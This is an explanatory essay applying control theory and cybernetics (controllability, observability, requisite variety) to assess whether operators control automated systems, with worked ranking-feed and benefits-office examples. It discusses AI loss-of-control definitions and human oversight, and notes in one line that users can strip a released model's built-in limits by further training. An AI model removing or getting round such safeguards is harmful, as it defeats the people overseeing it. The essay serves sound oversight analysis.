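# Controllability, observability and requisite variety: how to judge whether an operator controls an automated system

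## What control means in cybernetics and control theory

A system that decides which posts people see first on a social platform may use a model with millions of parameters, while the people who run it have a few settings and a dashboard. Three criteria help determine in what sense they can control it. Controllability and observability come from control theory, the mathematics of steering systems that change over time. Requisite variety comes from cybernetics, a broader study of regulation in machines, organisms and societies.

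A ranking system is an example of a learned decision system, which makes decisions using a model fitted to data rather than handwritten rules. The operator is the person or organisation whose control of the system is in question. Control depends on whether the few things the operator can set have enough effect on the things the operator cares about, and whether the operator can see enough to set them well. The number of parameters matters less than one might expect. A driver controls a car without choosing the position of each part, and can lose control of the same car on ice, even though it has the same number of parts.

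### The vocabulary, in a heated room

A room with a radiator and a wall thermostat can illustrate all the terms needed here. The control theorist Kalman, in the 1960 conference paper *On the General Theory of Control Systems*, defined the state of a system as the smallest set of numbers one must know at a given moment to predict its behaviour from then on, if one also knows what will be done to it. For the room, these numbers would include both the air temperature and the wall temperature, because warm air cools faster when the walls are cold. The thickness of the insulation is fixed, so it is part of the rule by which the state changes rather than part of the state. The parameters of a learned model are also part of that rule for as long as nobody retrains it.

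The radiator valve is a lever, which is an input the operator can set. Control theorists call it a control input, and they call the thermometer's measurement an output. In Kalman's examples, the levers of a car are its accelerator and steering wheel, and its measurements are the speedometer reading and whatever the driver sees of the road. A measurement usually contains less information than the state. Kalman (1968), in *Lectures on Controllability and Observability*, described outputs as many-to-one functions of the state, meaning that several different states can produce the same reading. For example, the thermometer can give the same reading in the room with cold walls and the room with warm walls.

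A disturbance is an influence that the operator does not choose and that can push the system away from the goal, such as an open window, a frosty night or the arrival of ten guests. The outcome is the result the operator cares about, here the warmth of the people on the sofa. It may differ from the measurement if the thermometer is at the other end of the room. The acceptable set is the range of outcomes that count as success, say 19 to 21 degrees at the sofa. Feedback means setting the levers according to measurements. The thermostat does this by opening the valve when the reading drops below the number on the dial and closing it when the reading rises above that number. A timer that heats the room from six to nine every morning, whatever the temperature, uses the same lever without feedback.

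### Regulation and control

People use "regulate" and "control" almost interchangeably, but Ashby (1956), in *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, gave them separate meanings that are useful for judging an operator. To regulate is to block disturbances. Ashby imagined a buyer who tests two thermostatic water-baths for a day against similar disturbances and then compares their temperature records. The buyer can't tell from the better bath's record what disturbances it was exposed to. Ashby called the number of distinguishable possibilities in a set its variety, and described a regulator as stopping the variety of the disturbances from reaching the outcome.

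A regulator can reduce the effect of disturbances passively or actively. A tortoise's shell absorbs almost all the effect of many kinds of bites and blows without any response from the tortoise. A fencer without armour has to watch the opponent and answer each attack with a suitable parry. Ashby was mostly concerned with active defence, since it depends on information and on having enough different moves. The heated room has both kinds, with insulation as the passive defence and a thermostat as the active one.

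In Ashby's usage, control is the choice of the target, as when somebody turns a thermostat from 20 to 18 and the room follows. In his diagram of control and regulation, a controller sets the regulator's target, disturbances arrive independently, and the regulator responds to both. Perfect regulation makes complete control possible, because the outcome then matches any target or sequence of targets the controller sets, whatever the disturbances. When regulation is inadequate, as when a boiler cannot keep up with a frost, somebody can still turn the dial, but the room's temperature varies with the weather.

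Control requires the regulator to be perfect for every target the controller might choose. In one of the games Ashby uses to explain regulation, the regulating player can always force one particular outcome, can sometimes force a second, and can never force a third. Similarly, a house with excellent heating but no cooling can be kept at some temperatures in July but not others. So a team that holds the amount of sensational material in a feed at its usual level through elections and holidays has shown that it can regulate. To show control, it would also have to move the level to a new value and keep it there.

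Ashby assumed throughout his book that outside considerations had already fixed the acceptable set, and Kalman set the desired state to zero for simplicity. Neither addressed whether a target is a good one, so anyone assessing an operator has to supply the goal separately.

### Two traditions

Regulating devices are much older than any theory of them. Bissell's *A History of Automatic Control* traces feedback to the float valves of Hellenistic water clocks and credits Cornelius Drebbel (1572–1633) with the first independent European feedback system, a furnace whose thermometer worked a valve in the flue. Screws altered the temperature the furnace would hold, so separate parts of the machine already handled regulation and control. Classical control theory emerged during and just after the Second World War, largely from work on anti-aircraft guns, which could need as many as fourteen operators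 under manual control. Cybernetics took shape in the same years.

Cybernetics in the United States grew out of conferences on feedback in biological and social systems, which the Josiah Macy, Jr. Foundation sponsored in New York between 1946 and 1953 (Umpleby, 2008, *A Short History of Cybernetics in the United States*). The mathematician Norbert Wiener named the field in a 1948 book. Ashby, an English psychiatrist and director of research at a hospital in Gloucester, wanted to know what principles must govern any attempt to restore normal function to a patient "of fearful complexity". His 1956 book contains the law of requisite variety and requires no mathematics beyond elementary algebra.

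Control engineers had been describing a system from the outside, by its response to each stimulus, and Wiener had taken over this view for cybernetics. According to Raginsky, in *The State–Space Revolution in the Study of Complex Systems*, this approach worked poorly for systems whose behaviour changes over time and for those with several inputs and outputs. It could also miss an instability inside the system. Engineers therefore began to describe the system's internal state and how it changes. Kalman took this approach in a paper he gave in Moscow in 1960, at the first world congress of the International Federation of Automatic Control. The paper set out controllability and observability as a pair, although Kalman later dated the first conscious steps to 1959. Gilbert (1963), in *Controllability and Observability in Multivariable Control Systems*, credits him with introducing both concepts,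 and blames a run of inaccurate stability analyses on engineers' failure to account for every part of a system's response.

Ashby and Kalman both took Claude Shannon as a model. Shannon's theory of information sets limits on communication that hold whatever the equipment. Ashby presented his law of requisite variety as the counterpart of one of Shannon's theorems, with disturbance in place of noise and the regulator in place of a channel that corrects errors. Kalman wanted general laws for control like those Shannon had found for communication, and hoped to learn how much information a given type of control requires.

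After that their subjects moved apart. Control theory grew with the space race and with computers in factories, and became such an ordinary part of other products that Åström and Kumar repeat an old description of it as a "hidden technology". The American Society for Cybernetics, in *A Timeline for the Evolution of Cybernetics*, describes cybernetics as threads of work that happened to meet in the 1940s and then diverged into an even greater range of fields. The separation affected the criteria. An operator of a real system has to deal with both disturbances and changes in the system over time, but Kalman's definitions of controllability and observability don't include disturbances, and Ashby's law has no equation for how the system changes.

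### The criteria in plain words

A system is controllable if the levers can move it from any state to any other in finite time. Kalman's definition required only that the levers can return the system from any state to the desired one, but the two requirements are equivalent for the linear systems he treated. Once the equations are known, a short calculation called the rank test for levers shows whether the system is controllable.

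A system is observable if the known inputs and the measurements over a stretch of time are enough to work out the state. One thermometer reading is not enough to work out how cold the walls are, but a series of readings after the valve closes may be, because the air cools faster when the walls are cold. Observability also has a rank test.

Controllability and observability also limit what anyone can learn about a system from its inputs and outputs. Kalman (1963) showed in *Mathematical Description of Linear Dynamical Systems* that, for linear systems, the relation between inputs and outputs determines only the part that is both controllable and observable. An operator who studies a system only by changing its inputs and reading its outputs can therefore build a model that fits every observation but omits part of the system, possibly a part whose state is growing.

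Requisite variety concerns the number of different responses a regulator has. If each disturbance needs a different response, a regulator with too few responses cannot stop every disturbance from affecting the outcome. Ashby's example is a press photographer with twenty subjects that differ in brightness and distance, who needs a camera with at least twenty settings to get uniform negatives. In general, if no single response gives the same outcome for two different disturbances, the number of distinct outcomes is at least the number of disturbances divided by the number of responses. This can be proved by counting entries in a table.

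Ashby concluded that Hitler's supposedly total control over Germany amounted, as regulation, to only one man-power. He left the truth of this claim for the future to test and thought its chief virtue was that it was exact. However, the figure depends on whom one counts. A ruler who acts through ministries and police has more possible responses than one man has, and an operator with automated tools has more than an operator with a dial.

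### A running example

The following ranking system is small enough to work through by hand. All its numbers are invented. Let x1 be the weekly exposure of users to sensational items and x2 the supply of creators who make such items. Both are deviations from the level the operator wants, so zero is the goal and a positive number is an excess. The operator's only lever, u, is a weight in the ranking formula, and a negative u pushes sensational items down. The only measurement is x1. From one week to the next the system changes as follows:

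x1 next week = 0.5 x1 + 0.4 x2 + u

x2 next week = 0.3 x1 + 0.9 x2

Half of any excess exposure carries over into the next week, and each unit of excess supply adds 0.4 units of exposure. Each unit of excess exposure adds 0.3 units to the supply of creators, and nine tenths of the excess creators stay on. The lever does not appear in the second line, so the operator can influence the supply of creators only by changing exposure and waiting.

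If the operator leaves the lever at zero, certain combinations of the two quantities make it easier to see whether an excess will die out, because each quantity depends on the other. Next week's value of x1 + 2 x2 is (0.5 x1 + 0.4 x2) + 2 (0.3 x1 + 0.9 x2), which is 1.1 x1 + 2.2 x2, or 1.1 times this week's value. The combination 3 x1 − 2 x2 shrinks to 0.3 times its value every week. The growth factors 1.1 and 0.3 are the eigenvalues of the system. For any two-variable system of this form, the eigenvalues are the solutions of a quadratic equation, here λ² − 1.4 λ + 0.33 = 0, where 1.4 is 0.5 + 0.9 and 0.33 is 0.5 × 0.9 − 0.4 × 0.3. A combination whose factor lies between −1 and 1 dies out by itself. One whose factor is above 1 grows, in this case by 10% a week, which doubles it in a little over seven weeks.

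Exposure and supply grow because of the loop between them. Neither would grow on its own, since exposure carries over at only 0.5 and supply at 0.9. The table shows the effect of a single 10-unit surge in exposure when the operator does nothing.

| Week | Exposure x1 (on the dashboard) | Supply x2 (not measured) | x1 + 2 x2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 0.0 | 10.0 |
| 1 | 5.0 | 3.0 | 11.0 |
| 2 | 3.7 | 4.2 | 12.1 |
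| 3 | 3.5 | 4.9 | 13.3 |
| 5 | 4.0 | 6.0 | 16.1 |
| 10 | 6.5 | 9.7 | 25.9 |
| 15 | 10.4 | 15.7 | 41.8 |

The dashboard looks reassuring for three weeks because exposure drops by almost two thirds. But the supply of creators rises throughout, and by week 15 exposure is higher than at the start.

Kalman noted in 1960 that when a lever has a maximum setting, it can bring back a part of the system with a growth factor above 1 only from a bounded set of states. In the example, the combination x1 + 2 x2 is multiplied by 1.1 each week, and u is added. If u is limited to one unit in either direction, the lever can cancel at most one unit of weekly growth, which is the amount the combination grows when it stands at 10. An operator who responds to the surge at once with the full lever can therefore only just hold the combination at 10. If the operator waits a week, the combination reaches 11 and the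 full lever can no longer stop it from growing.

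## Deciding who is to control what, and how closely

Whether the operator in the running example controls the ranking system depends on the requirement. Suppose again that a surge has put exposure 10 units above the goal, that the lever can move one unit in either direction, and that the operator immediately pushes it all the way down and keeps it there. Exposure falls to 4.0 after one week and 1.7 after three, then settles at about 1.4, while the supply of creators rises and settles at about 4.3. The table shows how the answer changes with the requirement, the disturbances and the strength of the lever.

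| Lever can move | Requirement | Further disturbance | Can the operator meet it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 unit | Exposure at 2 or less from week 3 on | None | Yes |
| 1 unit | Exposure at 2 or less from week 1 on | None | No, it is 4.0 in week 1 |
| 1 unit | Exposure at 1 or less, sooner or later, for good | None | No, it cannot stay below about 1.4 |
| 1 unit | Supply at 2 or less, sooner or later, for good | None | No, it settles at about 4.3 |
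| 1 unit | Exposure at 2 or less from week 3 on | Another surge, of 1 unit, in week 3 | No, after a dip it passes 2 again in week 12 and keeps growing |
| 2 units | Supply at 2 or less, sooner or later, for good | None | Yes, from week 6 |

An assessment has to begin by naming the operator, the boundary of the system, the outcomes, which of them are acceptable, the time allowed and the disturbances, because changing any of these can reverse the conclusion.

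### The operator, the boundary and the outcome

One organisation seldom controls every part of an automated system, so an assessor who asks only whether "we" control it will miss which organisation can change what. A bank that licenses a loan-scoring model, for example, may be able to set the cut-off score and overrule single decisions, while only the vendor can retrain the model or change the data it uses. If the model scores self-employed applicants wrongly, the vendor can correct the fault for all of them, but the bank can only overrule the affected decisions one at a time.

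The vendor can also lack the means to control the system. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, point out that a developer who publishes a model's parameters generally has no oversight of what others do with it, and that users can remove its built-in limits by training it further.

The same paper shows why the boundary matters, using an automated production line whose goods a person checks for quality. A manager can treat the line and the check as two systems, or as one system with a person inside it. If the check is inside the system, the inspector's power to reject goods is a lever, and the outcome is the number of faulty goods that reach customers. If the check is outside, the outcome is the number of faulty goods the line makes, which rejecting goods doesn't reduce. Whether the factory passes a test of control may therefore depend on where the manager draws the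 boundary.

The outcomes to be controlled also need to be specified carefully. In the ranking system, a single weight acts on all users. Suppose that each unit of downward push removes 0.7 units of exposure from adults and 0.3 from teenagers. Within the weight's range, the operator can choose the total reduction, but 70% of it always falls on adults and 30% on teenagers, so no setting protects teenagers alone. Output controllability is control theorists' term for the ability to bring chosen quantities to any desired values. Even if the weight had no limits, this operator could have output controllability for total exposure but not for the exposure of the two groups separately.

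### Control as setting and reaching goals

Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, criticize people who write about losing control of AI for rarely defining control. They define it as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals that are not a foregone conclusion, and to achieve them reliably. They define a goal as a desired state of the world or a set of such states, which is much the same as an acceptable set. Under this definition of control, nobody controls the sunrise, because it happens anyway, and an honest gambler doesn't control the lottery, because winning is possible but not reliable.

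To apply the condition about foregone conclusions, an assessor needs an estimate of what would happen if the operator did nothing. After the surge in the ranking example, exposure falls from 10 to 3.7 in two weeks even if nobody touches the lever. An operator who promised to get it below 4 by then would keep the promise without showing any control.

Chin and colleagues give four requirements for control:

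- The operator can set goals, and can change or abandon them when they fail.
- The means of reaching the goals include a working control loop, which senses the surroundings, decides what to do and intervenes.
- Those means have requisite variety, so that they can deal with the disturbances they meet.
- Any parts with goals of their own, such as employees or contractors, pursue goals that fit the operator's well enough.

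Ashby used "control" for setting the goal and "regulation" for what the loop and the variety serve. Within the loop, observability concerns sensing and controllability concerns intervening. None of the three criteria covers how well the operator's goals fit those of the staff, so an assessor has to examine that separately.

In this account, control always belongs to somebody and exists at some level. Chin and colleagues give the example of a shepherd who can move a flock without controlling each sheep. Similarly, a delivery company can get its parcels delivered on time while each driver decides how to drive. If a driver steals the load, the driver still controls their own goals, but the company has lost control of its delivery. So an operator can control one goal but not another, even when one is a step towards the other.

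The definition is too loose to use in an assessment. Chin and colleagues leave the meaning of "plausible" and "reliable" to whoever sets the goal, and they accept unstated goals that an observer infers from behaviour. That is reasonable for a whole research field or a nation. But an assessor who infers the goal from the results will conclude that the operator has control whatever happens. If a platform's feed filled with sensational items, the assessor would infer that the operator wanted them. The operator should write down the goal, with a figure for reliability such as 95 weeks in 100, before anyone looks at the results.

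### The person at the controls

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) consider a smaller unit, the individual who supervises a system. They see reducing risk as the main purpose of supervision, and say that a supervisor is effective if and only if four conditions are met.

Causal power means that the person can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects, or, in the terms used here, has levers that reach the outcome. A stop button that doesn't work is what Sterz and colleagues call a pseudo-option. Epistemic access means knowing enough to recognise the risk and to choose an action that reduces it. This requires more than observability. A person could work out the system's whole state from measurements and still not know which lever to move, so they also need some understanding of what each action will do.

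The other conditions are self-control, the ability to decide on an action and carry it out, and fitting intentions, which means wanting to reduce the risk. Boredom or lack of sleep can destroy self-control. Kalman's theory includes neither condition, because it assumes that the levers move as the control rule prescribes.

That assumption often fails when people are in the loop. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a report by the EDPS, the data protection authority for the EU's own institutions, describes a Polish system that sorted job seekers into three categories between 2014 and 2019. Employment advisers had the authority to change a category, but they had heavy workloads and little training, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited changes. The report also describes an experiment on hiring and lending with 1,400 professionals, some of whom saw recommendations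 from an AI system, either a version designed to reduce bias or one that was not. The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness. An assessor should therefore count the controls that staff will use under their actual instructions, which may be fewer than those in the manual.

Writers also differ on when oversight takes place. Sterz and colleagues use "oversight" for supervision at any stage, including intervention while the system runs. Manheim and Homewood reserve "control" for operational measures taken before or during operation to prevent failures. They use "oversight" for review after the event, or for policy and governance, which aim to detect failures, repair them or give people reasons to avoid the next one. In this sense, oversight can prevent a failure only by triggering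 a control. For example, an alarm that flags an anomaly doesn't prevent a failure unless somebody intervenes.

Whether oversight is enough depends on how much time there is to correct an error. A bank can often reverse a fraudulent transfer the next day. But if a family loses its benefit in March and its home in May, a successful appeal in June comes too late to save the home. Some processes, such as fuel injection in a car engine, run too fast for any person to intervene, so engineers have to build in the limits beforehand.

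### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. This oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Sterz and colleagues quote the article's fourth paragraph in the wording that the European Parliament approved shortly before the law was adopted. That paragraph lists five things the supervising person must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate to the circumstances".

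Clause (a) mainly requires sensing. The person must understand the system's capacities and limits and monitor its operation well enough to detect and address anomalies. But the clause specifies no detection rate, so a supervisor who notices one anomaly in ten and one who notices nine in ten could both claim to comply.

Clause (b) concerns the decision between sensing and intervening. The person must remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Awareness is hard to measure and may not help much. In a study that the EDPS describes, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. Their accuracy fell significantly when the suggestion was wrong, regardless of their experience.

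Clause (c) is again about sensing. It requires that the person can interpret the output correctly, for example with interpretation tools. Such tools can also make decisions worse. When 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for patients in written case descriptions, their accuracy dropped if a wrong recommendation came with a simple, easily understood explanation. The clause does not require testing whether people make better decisions with the tool than without it.

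The last two clauses are about intervention. Clause (d) requires that the person be able to decide not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. This power applies to single decisions, and the clause doesn't specify how many of them one person can handle in a day or whether the reversal must come before the harm. Clause (e) requires that the person be able to intervene in the operation or bring the system to a halt in a safe state, by a stop button or something similar. It is unclear what a safe state would be for a system that suspends benefit payments, because fraudulent claims would be paid if payments resumed when the system stopped, and honest claimants would go unpaid if they stayed frozen.

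Sterz and colleagues also point out that none of the clauses mentions the system's inputs, although a supervisor who cannot see an out-of-date income record may have no way of telling that the score based on it is wrong. They judge the list too vague to settle whether supervision is effective in a particular case, and expect technical standards and the courts to settle much of that. Article 14 is best read as a list of levers and measurements that ought to exist, and a system could have all of them and still leave its operator unable to keep outcomes in the acceptable set.

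These duties are not yet in force. Papers written before the summer of 2026 often give August 2026 as the start date for high-risk systems. An amending law has since moved it to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the kind of system, according to "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (*The National Law Review*, July 2026).

### A filled-in assessment sheet

The sheet below is for an imaginary benefits office, with invented figures. The office has bought a model that scores 10,000 claims a month for likely fraud. Any claim above a cut-off score loses its next payment unless a caseworker lifts the suspension. The last four rows adapt a form that Manheim and Homewood propose for documenting methods of supervision.

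| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Operator | The benefits office (the vendor needs a sheet of its own) |
| System boundary | The model, the cut-off, the automatic suspension and the caseworkers' review |
| Outcomes | Honest claimants who miss a payment; fraudulent claims that the office pays |
| Acceptable set | At most 20 honest claimants miss a payment and at most 60 fraudulent claims go through, in 11 months out of 12 |
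| Time allowed | Five working days from suspension to payday |
| Disturbances | Late records from employers, seasonal work, changes in benefit rules, new kinds of fraud |
| Levers | The cut-off; lifting a suspension; switching automatic suspension off. Only the vendor can retrain the model or change its inputs |
| Measurements | Scores, suspensions, lifted suspensions, appeals, money reclaimed |
| Not measured | Honest claimants who never appeal; fraud below the cut-off |
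| If no caseworker acts | 400 suspensions a month, of which a one-off study found 300 to be mistaken |
| Timing | Lifting a suspension before payday is control; appeals and the yearly audit are oversight |
| Human involvement | Caseworkers may lift suspensions without a manager's consent, but their targets reward closed cases |
| Conditions and likely failures | Caseworkers must see the income record behind a score; they may approve suspensions unread when the queue is long |
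| Next review | Every three months, and after any change to the model or the rules |

When no better measure exists, Manheim and Homewood suggest multiplying three rates: coverage, detection and remediation. Suppose that caseworkers review half of all suspensions, recognise 80% of the mistaken ones they review, and lift three quarters of those before payday. The product is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.75, or 30%. If the reviewed half is typical of the rest, caseworkers lift the suspensions of 90 of the 300 honest claimants in time. The other 210 miss a payment, which is over ten times the limit.

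Hiring enough caseworkers to review every suspension would rescue 180 honest claimants, twice as many as now, but still leave 120 without their money. Switching off automatic suspension would spare all 300 but let through the 100 fraudulent claims the system now stops, which would break the other limit. The remaining option is to raise the cut-off, but the office cannot yet say what that would do because nobody measures fraud below the cut-off. The office therefore cannot claim control to the standard it has set.

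### Two common errors

The office could make its results look much better by choosing a different outcome. Its dashboard already counts money reclaimed and could easily show the share of suspensions reviewed, but a caseworker can raise that share to 100% by opening each file and clicking. Large organisations have made serious mistakes by choosing measures for convenience. Chin and colleagues cite the bank Wells Fargo, which rewarded staff for the number of extra accounts customers opened and faced accusations that staff had set up fake ones. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, staff were supposed to check automated demands for the repayment of welfare benefits. According to the EDPS, performance targets prioritised the number of notices over their accuracy, and many employees processed them without proper review.

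Agreement between people and machine is also a poor choice of outcome. An audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendation in 95% of cases. They might do so because the system is excellent or because they have stopped thinking about its recommendations. It is better to write down the outcome first and then look for a way to measure it. The benefits office could fully investigate a random sample of claims each month, both above and below the cut-off. The EDPS warns that such reviews come after the decision has taken effect and can miss errors in cases outside the sample. Sampling would therefore give the office a measurement it lacks, but it would not correct wrong decisions before claimants' payments were due.

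The other error is to demand control of every internal variable, such as each of the fraud model's parameters. A driver can control a car without controlling each of its parts. If two versions of the model have different parameters but always suspend the same claimants, the difference does not affect the office's outcomes. Measurement can be selective too, since functional observability requires only that the operator can work out the chosen quantities.

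Some internal quantities belong on the sheet because they later change the outcome. In the ranking system, one is the supply of creators, and in the benefits office, another could be the record of past fraud findings. If investigators look mainly at claims that the model flags, they will find fraud mainly there, and a model retrained on their findings may flag the same groups even more. Manheim and Homewood mention predictive policing as a field where this kind of feedback has kept errors hidden. The office should therefore track who gets investigated, but it can leave the model's individual parameters alone.

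## Testing on paper whether the levers reach the outcome

The ranking operator's assessment sheet should include the supply of creators, even though no lever acts on it directly. Kalman's rank test shows whether a lever can move such a quantity indirectly, and an assessor can run the test on paper before anyone touches the system.

### Deriving the rank test

The running example is easier to handle if we group its numbers into a matrix A and a column B. A has rows (0.5, 0.4) and (0.3, 0.9) and describes how one week's state affects the next. B = (1, 0) gives the direct effect of one unit of the lever on exposure and on supply. Next week's state is A times this week's state plus B times u.

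Suppose exposure and supply both start at zero, and the operator sets the lever to u0 in the first week and u1 in the second. After one week the state is u0 B. Over the second week the system turns this into u0 AB and the lever adds u1 B, so the state after two weeks is u0 AB + u1 B. AB is (0.5, 0.3), because a unit of exposure leaves half a unit of exposure and 0.3 units of supply a week later. Since B, which is (1, 0), and AB point in different directions, some mixture of them gives any combination of exposure and supply. The operator chooses u0 to get supply right and then u1 to correct exposure. From another starting state, the operator works out where the system would drift by itself and makes up the difference between that and the target.

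A third week adds the column A²B, which is (0.37, 0.42). It equals 1.4 AB − 0.33 B, so it adds no new direction. The 1.4 and 0.33 are the same as in the quadratic equation for the eigenvalues. For a system with n quantities, the Cayley–Hamilton theorem guarantees that every later column is a mixture of the first n. So the assessor computes B, AB and so on up to Aⁿ⁻¹B and counts how many columns are independent. The system is controllable if this count, called the rank, equals n. If the rank is lower, allowing more weeks will not raise it. With several levers, B has one column for each.

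When time moves in steps, a system can sometimes return to zero from a state that the levers can't reach from zero, as Kalman pointed out in his 1968 lectures. For example, a system whose state resets to zero each week returns there without any lever, even if no lever can move it anywhere else. The rank test checks only whether the levers can reach every state from zero. Reaching and returning are equivalent unless A turns some nonzero combination of state variables into zero in a single step, which doesn't happen in the ranking system.

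An operator who can reach a state also may not be able to hold it. Each week, supply gains 0.3 units for each unit of exposure and loses a tenth of its current level, so it stays constant only when it is three times exposure. The operator can bring the system to zero exposure and one unit of supply, but supply will then fall.

According to a theorem in Kalman's lectures, an operator who sets the levers according to the full state can give a linear system any eigenvalues if and only if the system is controllable. In the ranking system, the rule u = −1.4 x1 − 3.1 x2 makes both eigenvalues zero, which removes any excess in two weeks. After the 10-unit surge, the rule first sets the lever to −14. Exposure swings to 9 units below normal while supply rises to 3, and a second setting of +3.3 brings both to zero. But this requires a lever fourteen times as strong as the one-unit lever assumed earlier,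 and it requires knowing the supply, which the dashboard doesn't show. Observability determines whether the operator can work out the supply, and it has a mirror-image test.

### When a failed test does no harm

If exposure had no effect on supply, the 0.3 in the second equation would be 0. AB would then be (0.5, 0), which points the same way as B, so the system would fail the test and the operator could not move supply at all. But supply would follow the rule x2 next week = 0.9 x2, so any excess would halve in under seven weeks without intervention. Control theorists call a system stabilisable if every part that the levers cannot reach dies away by itself. That is enough for an operator who only wants supply to return to normal eventually, but not for one who has promised to halve the excess within a month, since about two thirds of it would remain.

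If the 0.9 were also 1.1, the unreachable supply would grow by 10% a week, and no rule for setting the lever could stop it. An assessor who finds that a system fails the rank test should therefore work out the growth factor of the part the levers cannot reach before calling the failure serious.

The part that the levers can't reach may be a combination of quantities that they affect individually. Terrell (1999), in *Some Fundamental Control Theory I*, gives an example in which one input acts directly on two quantities. The input can steer them along the line where they are equal, but it has no effect on the difference between them, which decays at its own rate. Gilbert had found the same in two identical systems that share an input.

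The feed with adults and teenagers can behave this way. Suppose half of each group's excess exposure carries over every week. Each unit of push splits into 0.7 for adults and 0.3 for teenagers. Because 3 × 0.7 equals 7 × 0.3, the lever cannot change three times the adults' excess exposure minus seven times the teenagers'. That combination halves every week whatever the operator does.

A second form of the rank test, which Kalman credits to W. Hahn, finds such combinations directly. A linear system is controllable exactly when the levers act on every combination that has a growth factor of its own. In the original ranking system, the lever adds u to x1 + 2 x2, which has a growth factor of 1.1, and 3u to 3 x1 − 2 x2, which has a growth factor of 0.3 and so shrinks. The lever acts on both, so the system passes. To check only for stabilisability, the assessor can ignore combinations that shrink.

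### Why a pass proves little

The ranking system fails the test only if the coupling from exposure to supply is exactly zero, so a coupling of 0.0000003 passes just as 0.3 does. A larger system with one lever also fails only if a certain determinant, calculated from A and B, is exactly zero. Numbers drawn at random or estimated from noisy data almost never make this determinant zero, so almost every linear system passes with a single lever, however many quantities it has.

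A system can pass the test and still be impractical to control, as a small change to the feed with two groups shows. If 60% of the teenagers' excess carries over instead of 50%, the groups no longer respond identically and the system passes. In theory, the operator can now lower teenagers' exposure by one unit in two weeks and leave adults' exposure where it was. But the operator must push down by 33.3 units in the first week and up by 16.7 in the second, and adults' exposure drops by 23 units in between. No platform would make changes this large to lower exposure by one unit, and most could not.

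Control energy, the sum of the squared lever movements, measures this difficulty. The table gives the lever movements that raise supply by one unit with the least control energy, starting from normal and with exposure back at normal by the end. Lowering supply by one unit takes the same movements with the signs reversed.

| Effect of exposure on supply | Weeks allowed | Lever moves | Control energy |
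|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2 | 3.33, −1.67 | 13.9 |
| 0.3 | 4 | 1.06, 0.86, 0.40, −0.89 | 2.8 |
| 0.003 | 2 | 333, −167 | about 139,000 |
| 0.003 | 4 | 106, 91, 46, −59 | about 25,000 |

The rank test gives the same result in all four rows. When the coupling is a hundred times weaker, the operator must move the lever a hundred times further to get the same effect in two weeks, which takes ten thousand times the energy. Doubling the time cuts the energy by about four fifths in both systems, but the weakly coupled one still needs more than any realistic lever can supply.

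An operator usually has a hard limit on each move. If the lever can move one unit either way and the coupling is 0.3, supply can rise above normal by at most 0.3 units in two weeks, 0.72 in three and 1.21 in four. These figures are the edges of the reachable set, which is everything the lever can bring about in the given time. A one-unit change therefore takes four weeks. Moves of about 1, 0.9, 0.44 and −0.91 produce that change and return exposure to normal.

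### Control energy and the number of levers

Control theorists find the energy for every target at once with a matrix called the controllability Gramian. It is the sum of the columns B, AB and so on, one for each week allowed, after each is multiplied by its own transpose. For the ranking system over two weeks, the Gramian W has rows (1.25, 0.15) and (0.15, 0.09). The least energy needed to go from zero to a target x is xᵀW⁻¹x, where xᵀ is x written as a row. This gives 13.9 for one unit of supply, as in the table, and 1 for one unit of exposure.

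The eigenvalues of this W are about 1.27 and 0.071. Dividing one by the smaller eigenvalue gives 14.1, which is the energy required by the target of length one that needs the most. Here that target consists almost entirely of supply. A system with a zero eigenvalue fails the rank test, and one with an eigenvalue close to zero passes even though some states remain out of reach in practice. A lever that can move at most L units a week for T weeks can use at most T × L² of energy, so a target is impossible if the Gramian shows that it needs more.

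The smallest eigenvalue can shrink very fast as a system grows. *Controllability Metrics, Limitations and Algorithms for Complex Networks* (Pasqualetti, Zampieri and Bullo, 2013) describes a chain in which each quantity passes half its value to the next and the only lever acts on the first. The chain passes the rank test at any length, but each extra link multiplies the energy needed to reach the hardest target by four. In a chain of ten, moving the last quantity by one takes 262,144 units of energy.

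They also prove a limit for a whole class of networks. Let n be the number of quantities, m the number of levers and r the size of the largest eigenvalue. The hardest target of length one then requires at least

(1 − r²) / r^(2(n/m − 1))

units of energy, with n/m rounded up to a whole number. For 100 quantities and r = 0.9, the minimum is about 218 million with one lever, 10 with five levers and 1.3 with ten. Extra time does not lower it. If the energy is to stay within a fixed budget as the network grows, the number of levers has to grow in proportion.

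This form of the result applies to linear systems with fixed coefficients that meet three conditions. Influence must be symmetric, meaning that any two quantities affect each other equally; every disturbance must die out by itself; and each lever must act on one quantity and move independently of the others. The ranking system fails the first two conditions, since its two couplings differ and one combination of its quantities grows. Pasqualetti and colleagues have a more general bound that requires neither, but it covers only the parts of the system that die out, and strong asymmetry weakens it.

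Even where the bound applies, it concerns the energy needed to reach the hardest target. An operator who only wants such a network to return to normal doesn't need to use the levers, because the network returns by itself. The bound is a problem for an operator who must be able to impose any pattern on a hundred quantities, but it may not matter to one who cares about only three of them. The network's layout can also help. In a network of weakly linked clusters, the energy can depend on the clusters and their links rather than on the size of the whole network, provided there are levers at every node that connects one cluster to another and enough levers to control each cluster separately.

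### Counting levers from a wiring diagram

An assessor often knows which quantities affect which others but not how strongly. The assessor can then test for structural controllability by treating the strength of each existing link as an unknown number and checking whether the system would pass the rank test for almost all values of those numbers.

Liu, Slotine and Barabási (2011), in *Controllability of Complex Networks*, used this idea to count the levers that real networks need. They draw an arrow from each node to every node it affects, then select as many arrows as possible so that no two start at the same node and no two end at the same node. Each node that no selected arrow points to needs its own lever, and they call it a driver node. Suppose nine accounts do nothing but copy one popular account. Only one of the nine arrows can be selected, because they all start at the same node,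 so the ten accounts need nine levers. A lever on the popular account alone would move all nine copiers together.

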